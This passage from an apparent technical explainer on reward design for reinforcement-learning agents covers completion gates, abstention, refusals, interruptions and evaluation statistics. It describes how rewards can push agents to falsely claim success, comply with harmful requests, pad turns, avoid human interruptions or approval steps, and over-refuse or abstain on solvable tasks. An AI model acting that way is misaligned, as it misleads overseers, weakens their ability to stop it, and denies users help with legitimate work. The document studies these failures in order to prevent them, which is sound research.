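| Full attempts scored by tests, but only the first 40 turns used in the update | 49.8% |
| First 40 turns, scored by checklist | 51.6% |

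At the same number of training steps, the checklist method used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on full attempts. It discarded 9.9% of groups, compared with 34.3% for full attempts. In nearly 44% of its groups, all eight attempts would have had the same pass-or-fail result if run to the end, but with the checklist there were usable differences between attempts in most of those groups.

Leaving later turns out of training didn't teach the agent to rush. It submitted within 40 turns in 27.1% of training attempts, compared with 32.7% for the agent trained on full attempts, and the rate did not rise during training. The third row of the table also suggests that this agent would have gained little from training on its later turns.

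The 1.9-point advantage over full attempts is small, and the published margins of error do not cover variation between training runs. The token saving also doesn't account for preparing the checklists. During training, when two attempts had different test results, the checklist ranked them correctly only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Results also depend on when attempts are cut off. On one split, stopping after 10 turns gave 48.1% and stopping after 20 gave 48.3%, both below the 49.7% from full attempts. Stopping after 30 gave 49.8%, and after 40 gave 52.7%. The agent typically made its first edit around turn 22 and first tested an edit around turn 28, so attempts cut off at 10 or 20 turns often contained little to judge. In a separate test with another model, average checklist scores for the same attempts rose from 0.43 at turn 10 to 0.85 at turn 100, so scores are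 comparable only between attempts cut off at the same turn.

This agent could already fix 44.5% of the bugs before training, so it knew how to finish. An agent that rarely finishes produces few successful attempts from which to build a checklist, and it has not yet learned the closing steps that the method leaves out. A developer could build the checklists from a stronger model's attempts, but the agent would still have to learn to finish some other way, such as by imitation.

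## Refusals, questions and interruptions

Some attempts should end without the requested result. A user may ask for something harmful or impossible, or leave out a detail that the agent needs. A person may stop the agent partway through. A gate that gives positive reward only for the requested result treats all of these endings as unfinished and assigns them u.

A completion gate gives positive reward only for finished attempts, so it trains the agent to continue rather than stop, ask a question or refuse. If a task is impossible, an honest attempt can never pass, so falsely claiming success has a higher expected reward even if the checker rarely accepts false claims. An agent that lacks a detail can expect more reward from guessing than from stopping to ask, and an agent given a harmful request can get positive reward only by carrying it out.

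Experiments with mathematics problems show this effect. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. One seven-billion-parameter model gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

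*AbstentionBench* (2025) found a similar decline in Tülu, an openly documented model, after reinforcement learning on mathematics and checkable instructions. However, Tülu's earlier imitation training had already caused a sharp drop on questions with missing context, so the reward is not the only possible cause.

### Letting justified stops through the gate

A designer can widen the completion test so that C = 1 if the agent delivers the result or stops justifiably. Q is then 1 for a correct result and some value a for a justified stop. The training system needs a way to identify justified stops, and for harmful requests it can use a label in the training data. Sha and colleagues' reward works this way, giving a refusal the full score when the request is harmful.

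In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter agent to operate a desktop computer. Their reward multiplies task completion, scored from 0 to 1, by a factor that drops to 0 if the agent ever triggers a planted hazard, such as using a phishing page. An openly harmful request has no legitimate completion, so a refusal could never score above zero. They therefore taught the agent to refuse by having it imitate examples, then used ordinary tasks for reinforcement learning.

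That last stage raised the agent's success rate on a desktop benchmark from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks it avoided fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. The agent kept most of its safe behaviour, though the test counts an attack as avoided whenever the harmful outcome doesn't occur, even if the attempt failed for some other reason.

### When giving up earns more than trying

Suppose a correct result earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an honest report of failure earns a on any task. An agent that solves a task with probability p should attempt that task only if p is greater than a. At a = 0.3, it gives up at once on every task that it solves less than 30% of the time, including tasks it could have learned to do.

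This threshold holds only if the agent can't tell when it has failed. An agent that can always tell can try first and report failure only if the attempt fails. This earns *p* + (1 − *p*)·*a* on average, which exceeds *a* whenever *p* is above zero. With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3, for example, trying first earns 0.44. Giving the agent a way to check its work, such as tests it can run, therefore reduces its incentive to give up early.

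An honest report of failure also has to earn more than a false claim of success. If the checker accepts a fraction f of false claims and the rest earn 0, the reward for an honest report, a, must exceed f. The designer can instead set a = 0 and score a rejected claim at −0.5. A false claim then earns f − 0.5·(1 − f) on average, which is negative if f is below one-third. As under an ordinary gate, only a result that the checker accepts can earn positive reward. But honest mistakes also get −0.5, so an agent that can't check its work earns more on average by reporting failure on any task that it solves less than a third of the time.

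These thresholds compare average rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can override them. Suppose the agent tries and fails in six of a group's eight attempts, and reports failure in the other two for a reward of a = 0.01. The reports get an advantage of +1.73 and the failed attempts get −0.58, the same as if a were 0.5. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, about 74% of groups with six real attempts contain no success. Training would therefore favour giving up, even though the average reward for trying is five times as high.

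### Paying only on impossible tasks

A stricter rule pays a only if the task really is impossible. Let s be the agent's belief that the task is impossible, and p its chance of success if the task is possible. Stopping earns s·a on average and trying earns (1 − s)·p, so the agent should stop when

s·a > (1 − s)·p

With s = 0.3, a = 1 and p = 0.4, stopping earns 0.30 and trying earns 0.28. The agent therefore stops, even though the task is probably possible by its own estimate. Over 100 such tasks, always stopping produces 30 correct reports, while always trying solves 28 tasks. If users value a solved task more than a correct report, the agent is giving up needlessly.

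Rearranging the rule gives the belief above which stopping earns more, s = p / (a + p).

| Chance of success if possible | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 62% | 80% |
| 40% | 29% | 44% | 67% |
| 10% | 9% | 17% | 33% |

Weak agents give up most readily. When a = 1, an agent that solves 10% of possible tasks should stop once it thinks there is a 9% chance that the task is impossible. It then misses the practice that would raise p, its success rate on possible tasks.

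Lowering a may have no effect under the usual group-relative advantage, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of attempts at an impossible task, the only rewards are a and 0, so after the division only their order matters. A designer can instead skip the division or change the share of impossible tasks in training. That share matters because it is also the natural value of s for an agent that cannot yet tell possible tasks from impossible ones.

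### Adding unanswerable problems

Song and colleagues tested this remedy by replacing part of their training data with unanswerable problems. They made these by having another model, o3-mini, rewrite competition problems, for example by deleting a key fact. A reply earned a reward of 1 only if it said "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem or correctly answered one of the others. The table compares ordinary training with training on a mix in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable.

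| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Solved grade-school problems | Solved competition problems (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to refuse unanswerable problems but became less accurate on answerable ones. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of problems were unanswerable, probably because it almost never refused at first, so training had few refusals to reinforce. When that share rose to 30%, it refused about 90% of the unanswerable problems. With half of the problems unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

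Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also refused more often outside mathematics. Its refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, rose from 9% to 99%. But Song and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics and physics, so the model may have learned to refuse many factual questions it could have answered.

The labels were also imperfect. About 13% of 300 rewritten problems failed a manual check, so the reward may sometimes have favoured refusing a problem that had an answer.

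### Waiting for missing information

When a task is underspecified, the timing of the answer also matters, because the missing detail may arrive later. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations in which the user reveals a problem piece by piece. In such conversations, models often answer too early and then build on their own wrong guesses.

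The training used 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems, split into as many as five pieces, and three kinds of conversation:

- The user states the whole problem at once, and a correct answer earns 1.
- The user reveals every piece over several turns, and a correct final answer earns 1.
- The conversation ends with some pieces still missing, and a final reply containing the word "Abstain" earns 1.

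Everything else earns 0. The model has no warning that a conversation will end early, so it has to judge at each turn whether it has enough information.

Li and colleagues increased the difficulty in stages. The model first trained on whole problems, and its recent average reward on these became the baseline. It then trained on problems split into two pieces, and moved up to three, then four, then five pieces each time its average reward reached 80% of that baseline. In the last stage, the number of pieces varied at random. By default, 10% of the multi-turn conversations had missing pieces.

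The main measure is a model's accuracy on problems given in pieces divided by its accuracy when it sees all the pieces together. For an eight-billion-parameter model, this ratio rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. The share of conversations with missing pieces in which the model recognized that it could not yet answer rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Training the model to imitate a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, left the ratio almost unchanged at 62.7% and raised that share only to 49.0%. Accuracy also rose on database queries given in pieces, from 46.1% to 63.2%, although the training data contained no database queries.

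Li and colleagues then varied the share of conversations with missing pieces for a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model. The last column uses the stopping rule with a = 1 to calculate a threshold for the success rate on complete problems. Below that threshold, a model that can't tell complete problems from those with missing pieces would earn more by always abstaining.

| Share with missing pieces | Accuracy ratio | Correct abstentions | Always abstaining earns more below |
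|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 23.0% | – |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% | – |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% | 11% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% | 25% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% | 43% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% | 67% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% | 100% |

When abstaining earned no reward, the model abstained less often than before training, as expected from the payoffs. At 50%, it abstained almost every time information was missing, but it also largely stopped solving complete problems. A developer who tracked only correct abstentions would have chosen this setting, even though it was the worst. The last column is only a rough guide because the training used group-relative advantages and the model could partly tell the conversations apart.

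The stages also mattered. Without them, the smaller model's accuracy ratio was 63.2% and its abstention rate was 57.8%. The results were worse when the model needed only 60% of the baseline to advance, with an accuracy ratio of 40.9% and an abstention rate of 47.6%.

The abstention check only searches for the word "Abstain", so a reply containing both that word and a correct answer could pass whichever check applied. In testing, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the model had said that the problem was not yet solvable, a check that is harder to pass by accident.

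Abstaining is also less helpful than asking for the missing detail. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a three-billion-parameter model to follow a refusal with a clarification. Training for an agent can go further by having a simulated user answer the question, so that the attempt continues and the reward depends on the final result. A needless question then earns nothing by itself. If asking instead ends the attempt and avoids a bad score, the agent has an incentive to ask whenever the work looks risky, as Cursor found with Composer.

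### Impossible tasks with no reward for stopping

*BENCH2ROBUST*, which trained customer-service agents with failing tools, included impossible tasks but did not reward agents for recognizing them. Chen and colleagues gave each training task one of three conditions. In the first, the original tool could still work after a retry. In the second, the system blocked one tool for the whole attempt, so the agent had to switch to an equivalent. In the third, which made the task impossible, the system blocked every route to the result, and the right response was to hand the customer over to a human.

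Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might have encouraged the agent to give up early on solvable tasks. Instead, they instructed the agent in the prompt to stop and hand over only after retrying and trying alternatives. Impossible tasks made up 10% of tasks in the fourth of five training phases and 25% in the last.

The reward gave the agent little reason to follow that instruction. On an impossible task, the agent could earn only partial credit, with no bonus for a timely handover. Only the penalty for repeated calls gave it a reason to stop.

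The grouping may also have discouraged correct handovers. The training system compared 16 attempts in each group, eight with working tools and eight with failing tools that made the task impossible. Suppose five of the attempts with working tools succeed and earn 1, while the other three earn 0. Suppose also that all eight attempts with failing tools carry out half of the required actions, hand over correctly and earn 0.15. The average reward is about 0.39, so every correct handover gets an advantage of −0.57. Comparing attempts with failing tools only with each other would avoid this.

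During training, the share of attempts that ended in a handover rose from 23.7% before the impossible tasks appeared to 33.3% in later phases. Chen and colleagues rightly treat this as a diagnostic, not a measure of correct stopping. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, handing over 62% of them would produce the same rise without any change in behaviour on the others, but giving up more often on solvable tasks could also produce it. The final tests used only solvable tasks, so they can't show which happened.

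### When a person stops the agent

An interruption differs from a refusal because the agent doesn't choose it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot. The designer wants the robot to carry in boxes from outside, so it earns 1 for doing that and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, and the trip earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, going outside now earns 0.5 on average, so the interruptions lead the robot to learn to stay indoors.

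Interruptions had a similar effect in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, where a simulated lunar lander learned to avoid emergency stops by a simulated expert even when the stops carried no penalty. Its training combined a penalty for each stop, set to zero in that test, with a pull towards a policy learned by imitation.

The researchers' remedy resembles the one for time limits that exist only in training: it treats the stop as a truncation. Let e be 1 if the expert intervened and 0 otherwise, and let V(s′) be the critic's estimate of the reward still to come from the next state s′. If the stop counts as an ending, the critic learns that the step was worth −e. If it counts as a truncation, the step is worth

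−e + γ·V(s′)

Suppose V(s′) is 10, γ is 0.99, and the designer sets a penalty of 1 for interruptions. An ordinary step into s′ is worth 9.9. If the interruption counts as an ending, the interrupted step is worth −1, a loss of 10.9. If it counts as a truncation, the step is worth 8.9, and the loss equals the penalty. With truncation and a penalty of zero, an interrupted step is worth as much as an ordinary one.

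Even with this correction, avoiding interventions is a poor substitute for learning the task. When the expert intervened only if the lander descended too fast near the ground, a lander trained purely to avoid interventions stayed in the air. One also trained to stay close to its original policy learned to land. In another test, the first method succeeded 62% of the time when the expert reacted at once, but 1% of the time when the expert reacted 32 steps late. The second method succeeded 99% of the time in both cases.

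### How far this carries over to language models

These experiments used simulated robots and simulated experts, so they don't show how often language-model agents learn to avoid interruptions. But the same arithmetic applies to those agents when a completion gate scores an interrupted attempt at u. The gate treats the interruption as an ending, so the agent loses all the reward it might have earned by finishing. Training could then reinforce behavior that prevents interruptions, such as acting before a reviewer looks or not asking for approval.

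The group-relative method has no critic to estimate V(s′), but it can use the average score of the uninterrupted attempts instead. Suppose a person stops two of eight attempts for reasons unrelated to their quality. If three of the other six solve the task and earn 1, and three fail and earn 0, the average is 0.5.

| Score for an interrupted attempt | Its advantage | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
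| 0 | −0.77 | Avoiding interruptions |
| 0.5, the average of the other six | 0 | Neither |
| 1 | +0.77 | Seeking interruptions |

Giving an interrupted attempt the average score amounts to masking it. With either method, if people stop the agent mainly when it is about to fail, the agent can avoid a bad score by being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories from training can itself introduce bias.

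A designer can reduce this problem by penalizing the harmful action instead of the interruption. If an agent starts deleting a user's files and a person stops it, the deletion should receive the same penalty as it would have if nobody had noticed. Where possible, the training system can also let the agent resume after an interruption and score the final result, as it would for an attempt that the scheduler paused.

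### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it could if it were never interrupted again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task. When someone presses the stop button, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, such as standing still. Early in training it sometimes ignores the button, because constant interruptions could prevent it from exploring enough to learn, but the probability that it obeys then rises towards 1.

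Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, values each step by the best action available next, even if an interruption forces a different one. Its estimates therefore approach those of an uninterrupted agent. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

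An example with two routes shows how a safely interruptible agent differs from one that counts interruptions as part of the task. Without interruptions, the better route is worth 2 and the other 1.8. If an interruption on the better route forces a worthless action at least half the time, that route is worth at most 1.75. The agent that counts interruptions then switches to the 1.8 route and is never interrupted again. The safely interruptible agent still learns to prefer the route worth 2.

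The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa cover a finite set of situations, all reachable from one another, and describe behaviour only after unlimited experience. They also assume the reward function is correct, so they offer no protection if the agent pursues the wrong goal. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of learning a value for each action, can easily be made safe in this sense. The group-relative methods used for language models are policy-search methods.

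Interruptions that permanently end an attempt are harder to handle. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that switching off learning when someone presses the button doesn't solve the problem if the press also ends the trial, because the agent still collects less reward. Ignoring the interruption is also not the right behaviour when it is planned, since an agent that knows a shutdown is coming at 2 a.m. should save its work and leave things in order. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that planned interruptions may need a completely different solution.

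## Testing whether a gate helped

A designer can catch many faults in a gate before training starts by writing down what each possible ending would earn.

### A payoff table

Suppose a coding agent has 15 turns and a first-draft reward function. C is 1 if the agent calls Submit, and u is 0. The agent earns 1 for a patch that passes the tests and loses 0.5 for one that fails, a penalty meant to discourage careless work. Each valid call adds 0.02. Most training tasks are fixable bugs. A few are harmful requests, such as adding code that records users' passwords, and a few are impossible, such as satisfying two tests that contradict each other.

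| Task | Ending | First draft | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixable bug | Working patch on turn 10 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Fixable bug | Failing patch on turn 10 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Fixable bug | Empty patch on turn 15 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Fixable bug | Out of turns | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fixable bug | Mistaken report that it is impossible | 0 | −0.5 |
| Harmful request | Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful request | Out of turns | 0 | −0.5 |
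| Harmful request | Working patch on turn 10 | 1.2 | −1 |
| Impossible task | Honest report | 0 | 1 |
| Impossible task | Failing patch on turn 10 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Impossible task | Out of turns | 0 | −0.5 |

Groups never mix tasks, so only rows for the same kind of task need to be compared. The first draft fails on all three kinds of task. On a fixable bug, running out of turns earns more than submitting a failing patch, and an agent that pads an empty patch with valid calls until turn 15 outscores one that makes a real repair attempt. On a harmful request, complying earns 1.2 and refusing earns nothing. On an impossible task, an honest report earns no more than running out of turns.

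The corrected version sets C = 1 only if the patch changes the repository or the task's label justifies stopping. It drops the credit for valid calls, raises the reward for a failing patch to 0, and sets u by the earlier rule, below the reward for every finished attempt except the harmful patch. Mistaken reports of failure count as unfinished, which also makes the agent slower to give up. If the agent can fix 40% of fixable bugs, reporting failure now earns more on average than attempting a fix only when the agent puts the chance that the task is impossible above 47%. That threshold was 29% when mistaken reports earned 0.

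Each row should show the maximum reward an agent could collect with that ending. If the table assumes that the agent submits an empty patch on turn 1, it is easy to miss the case where the agent takes extra turns before submitting it.

### A comparison that changed only the gate

Tao, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested a completion gate on its own in *Visual Parallel Search*. Their four-billion-parameter agent answers questions about large images. It can send the tiles of an image to several copies of a model at once, read their reports, and zoom in on a region. Two training runs started from the same weights and used the same random seed. Each made 40 updates, with eight attempts at each of eight questions per update. In one run, unfinished attempts received no reward for correctness. The other run kept the existing reward, which could credit an answer in an unfinished attempt.

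They evaluated both agents five times on the same 200 questions, counting every unfinished attempt as wrong.

| Evaluation | Correct, gated | Correct, no gate | Unfinished, gated | Unfinished, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.0% | 69.0% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| After 10 updates | 69.5% | 69.5% | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| After 20 | 69.5% | 71.5% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| After 30 | 72.0% | 73.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
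| After 40 | 75.5% | 69.5% | 7.0% | 11.0% |

At the end of training, the gated agent answered 151 questions correctly and left 14 unfinished, while the ungated agent answered 139 correctly and left 22 unfinished. But the ungated agent was ahead after 20 and 30 updates, and the two agents scored two points apart in the first row, when their weights were identical. Averaged over the four evaluations after training began, the gated agent's accuracy was only 0.6 points higher. Its lead in the share of questions finished was more consistent, at about two points.

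The gate also changed very few rewards. It applied to 105 of the run's 2,560 training attempts, and most of those would have scored zero anyway. Applying it lowered average correctness in training from 72.34% to 72.23%, a difference of about three attempts. Changing three rewards could still make two runs diverge, but it is unlikely to have caused a six-point improvement.

Before the experiment, a developer can score a batch of recorded attempts with and without the gate and count how many rewards and advantages change. If almost none do, the experiment needs tasks on which more attempts run out of budget after earning some reward.

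### The paired test

Both agents answered the same 200 questions, so Tao and colleagues could compare them question by question. They used McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both agents got right or both got wrong. Of the 36 questions left, the gated agent answered 24 correctly and the other agent answered the remaining 12 correctly.

If the two agents were equally good, each of those 36 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction:

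p = 2 · [C(36,0) + C(36,1) + … + C(36,12)] / 2^36 ≈ 0.065

Here C(36,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 36. For unfinished attempts, the split was 15 to 7 and the p-value was 0.134. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact form of the test detects real differences considerably less often than the mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Mid-p gives 0.047 for the accuracy result. A conclusion that depends on the choice between standard variants is too fragile to rely on.

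Even a p-value of 0.001 would be evidence only that these two trained agents differ on questions like these, not that the gate caused the difference, because a second pair of training runs might have reversed the result. Of the 200 questions, 196 had also appeared in the agents' earlier imitation training. Tao and colleagues call the result a pilot signal and did not test whether it carried over to other benchmarks.

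### How many questions and how many runs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the number of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, an evaluation needs about

n = 7.85 · v / δ²

questions, where v is the variance of the difference between the two agents' scores on a question. With one answer per question, v is the share of questions on which only one agent is correct, minus δ². In this comparison, that share was 36 out of 200, or 0.18.

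Detecting a six-point difference therefore takes about 385 questions, and detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,560. With 200 questions, the test could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more.

Asking each question several times also makes smaller differences detectable. In a 198-question example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, in paired comparisons, variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. One of his examples compares two training runs on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per bug, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model)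 raised it to 3.5.

More questions measure a pair of agents more precisely, but only more training runs can show how much the result varies from run to run. Verma gives the matching formula for the number of runs with each reward function:

n = 7.85 · 2σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the final score across independent runs. Variation between checkpoints within one run is not a substitute for σ.

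Published values of σ vary widely. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with three seeds and found a σ of about one point. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found values between 0.2 and 1 point for coding models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times. Two runs scored near 76% and one scored 68.7%, giving a σ of 4.4 points. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a computer-use agent to correct specific mistakes. On the hardest corrections, σ was about 30 points, and the same settings gave a success rate of 5% in one run and 86% in another.

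| Spread between runs (σ) | Runs per reward function, 6-point difference | Runs per reward function, 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 |
| 4.4 points | 9 | 34 |
| 5 points | 11 | 44 |
| 30 points | about 390 | about 1,570 |

The first row is too optimistic, since one or two runs cannot establish that σ is small. Even three runs leave σ very uncertain. For the 4.4-point spread, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. A sensible plan is to train three runs with each reward function, estimate σ from them, then decide whether the budget allows the rest. For a six-point effect like the one in *Visual Parallel Search*, 400 questions and about ten runs with each reward function is a reasonable target if σ is near 5 points.

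Changing the seed alone may not be enough, because Sahu and Pandey found that the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from which batch of training data they had collected and from differences between runs that they could not control. They also estimate that, with a spread of 30 points, a method that truly adds 7.7 points would appear to lower the score in at least a third of single comparisons. Their training sets were very small, so larger runs should usually be steadier.

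### What to log during training

Four measurements show most of a gate's effect: the share of attempts that finish, the share of finished attempts that solve the task, the number of turns used, and why each attempt ended. Multiplying the first two gives the overall solve rate.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts finish, overall solve rate flat | Empty or careless submissions | The share of submissions that change the repository |
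| More attempts finish, overall solve rate rises | The agent submits work it used to leave unsubmitted | Whether the gain survives a larger budget |
| Fewer attempts finish, but more of those are solved | The agent runs out of budget on harder tasks | Results on tasks that both versions finish |
| Fewer turns, lower solve rate | Premature stops | Whether stopped attempts succeed when resumed |
| Turns rise towards the limit, solve rate flat | Padding or looping | Repeated calls, and progress rewards per turn |
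| Reward rises, solve rate on unseen tasks falls | The agent is exploiting the reward | Each part of the reward separately |

The bug-fixing agent trained with Gated Reward Accumulation showed the first pattern, with many more submissions and no more solved bugs.

In the third pattern, the agent answers more accurately on the questions it finishes but finishes fewer of them, which can be mistaken for progress. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues trained the main agent and the tile readers together. The new main agent was right on 91% of the questions it finished, compared with 86% for the version before reinforcement learning. But it finished only 720 of 800 questions, compared with 789, so its overall accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.1%. It gained 18 correct answers on the questions both versions finished, but lost 40 on the 73 questions that only the earlier version finished.

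The new agent averaged about twice as many tool calls. Of its 80 unfinished attempts, 36 reached the turn limit and 40 filled the context window.

A developer who doesn't know why each attempt ended can also blame the agent for a software fault. In an early evaluation, the same project's starting model answered 567 of 800 questions correctly, but 160 questions had failed while a server was unresponsive. When the evaluation was repeated without that problem, the model answered 658 correctly.

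In their study of the telecom support tasks, Wang and colleagues distinguish endings that a single "unfinished" label would combine. In a dead end, the agent writes an ordinary message without the expected status marker, and the software closes the session. In a premature stop, the agent declares the task complete too early. In a stall, the agent hands the conversation back to a user who has nothing to add. Across 336 sessions in which the model's own marker controlled the ending, 114 ended correctly, 62 were dead ends and 8 were premature stops. When the software decided when to end the session instead, 164 ended correctly and there were no dead ends or premature stops, so those failures needed a change to the software rather than a different reward.

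The log should also record the raw signal used to set C. In the gate comparison, general truncation flags marked about half of all training attempts in both runs, although only about 4% were unfinished. A gate that used those flags would have removed the reward from many finished attempts.

### Testing at other budgets

A gate may teach an agent to fit its work into the training budget without making the work any better. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates the two effects for models that write a single long answer. If f is the share of answers that finish and a is the share of finished answers that are correct, a change in accuracy splits into

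finishing: (f_new − f_old) · a_new

reliability: f_old · (a_new − a_old)

In the final evaluation in *Visual Parallel Search*, f rises from 89% for the ungated agent to 93% for the gated one, and a rises from 78.1% to 81.2%. Finishing more often accounts for about 3.2 points of the six-point gap, and greater reliability for about 2.8. This split does not show what caused either part.

Yang compared 20 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Yang's explanation is that an unfinished answer scores zero whatever it contains, so under a tight limit the first difference training can detect is whether an answer finished.

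Much of that gain disappeared at a higher token limit. On problems where the trained models had finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% at that limit and the untrained models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the untrained models reached 80%. A short limit can also make training look harmful. Three models trained with long limits scored below their starting versions on physics problems at 16,000 tokens, but not at the limits used in their training.

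Researchers could train two coding agents with a 15-turn limit, one with the gate and one without, then give both the same test at limits of 8, 15 and 30 turns and report the finish rate beside each score. If the gated agent leads at 15 turns but not at 30, it has mainly learned to finish in time, which still benefits users who run it with 15 turns. If it falls behind at 30 because it keeps submitting on turn 5, training has made it stop too early. A lead at all three limits, with a higher share of its finished patches passing, would be better evidence that its repairs have improved.

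### Testing when the agent should stop

An agent that always stops gets a perfect score on tasks where stopping is right, so each of those tasks needs a close counterpart where the agent should continue. Sahu and Pandey ran into this problem with an agent that ordered a logo on a copy of the freelancing site Fiverr. After the order went through, the agent sometimes kept clicking and placed another. They trained it to end the task with a "done" action. On new screens showing a completed order, it did so 97% of the time, up from zero.

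The correct action on every screen in that test was to stop. When trained on only eight examples, the agent also declared some incomplete orders done. Sahu and Pandey corrected this by having a second model approve each "done" action before the software accepted it.

Their experiment also shows a limit of using rewards alone. The untrained agent never tried "done" on the training screens, and its rate of doing so stayed at zero after reinforcement learning without examples to imitate. A gate has the same limit, because it can reinforce a correct stop only after the agent has tried one.

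For the coding agent, a test set could pair two contradictory tests with a version without the contradiction, a request to record passwords with a request to record login times, and a bug report missing a vital detail with the complete report. The developer should report how often the agent stops in each half of the pairs. Suppose one agent stops correctly on 90% of the impossible tasks and wrongly on 5% of their fixable counterparts, while another stops on 95% and 40%. The second looks better on the impossible tasks alone, but over 100 pairs it stops correctly on five more of them and abandons 35 more bugs that it could have tried to fix.
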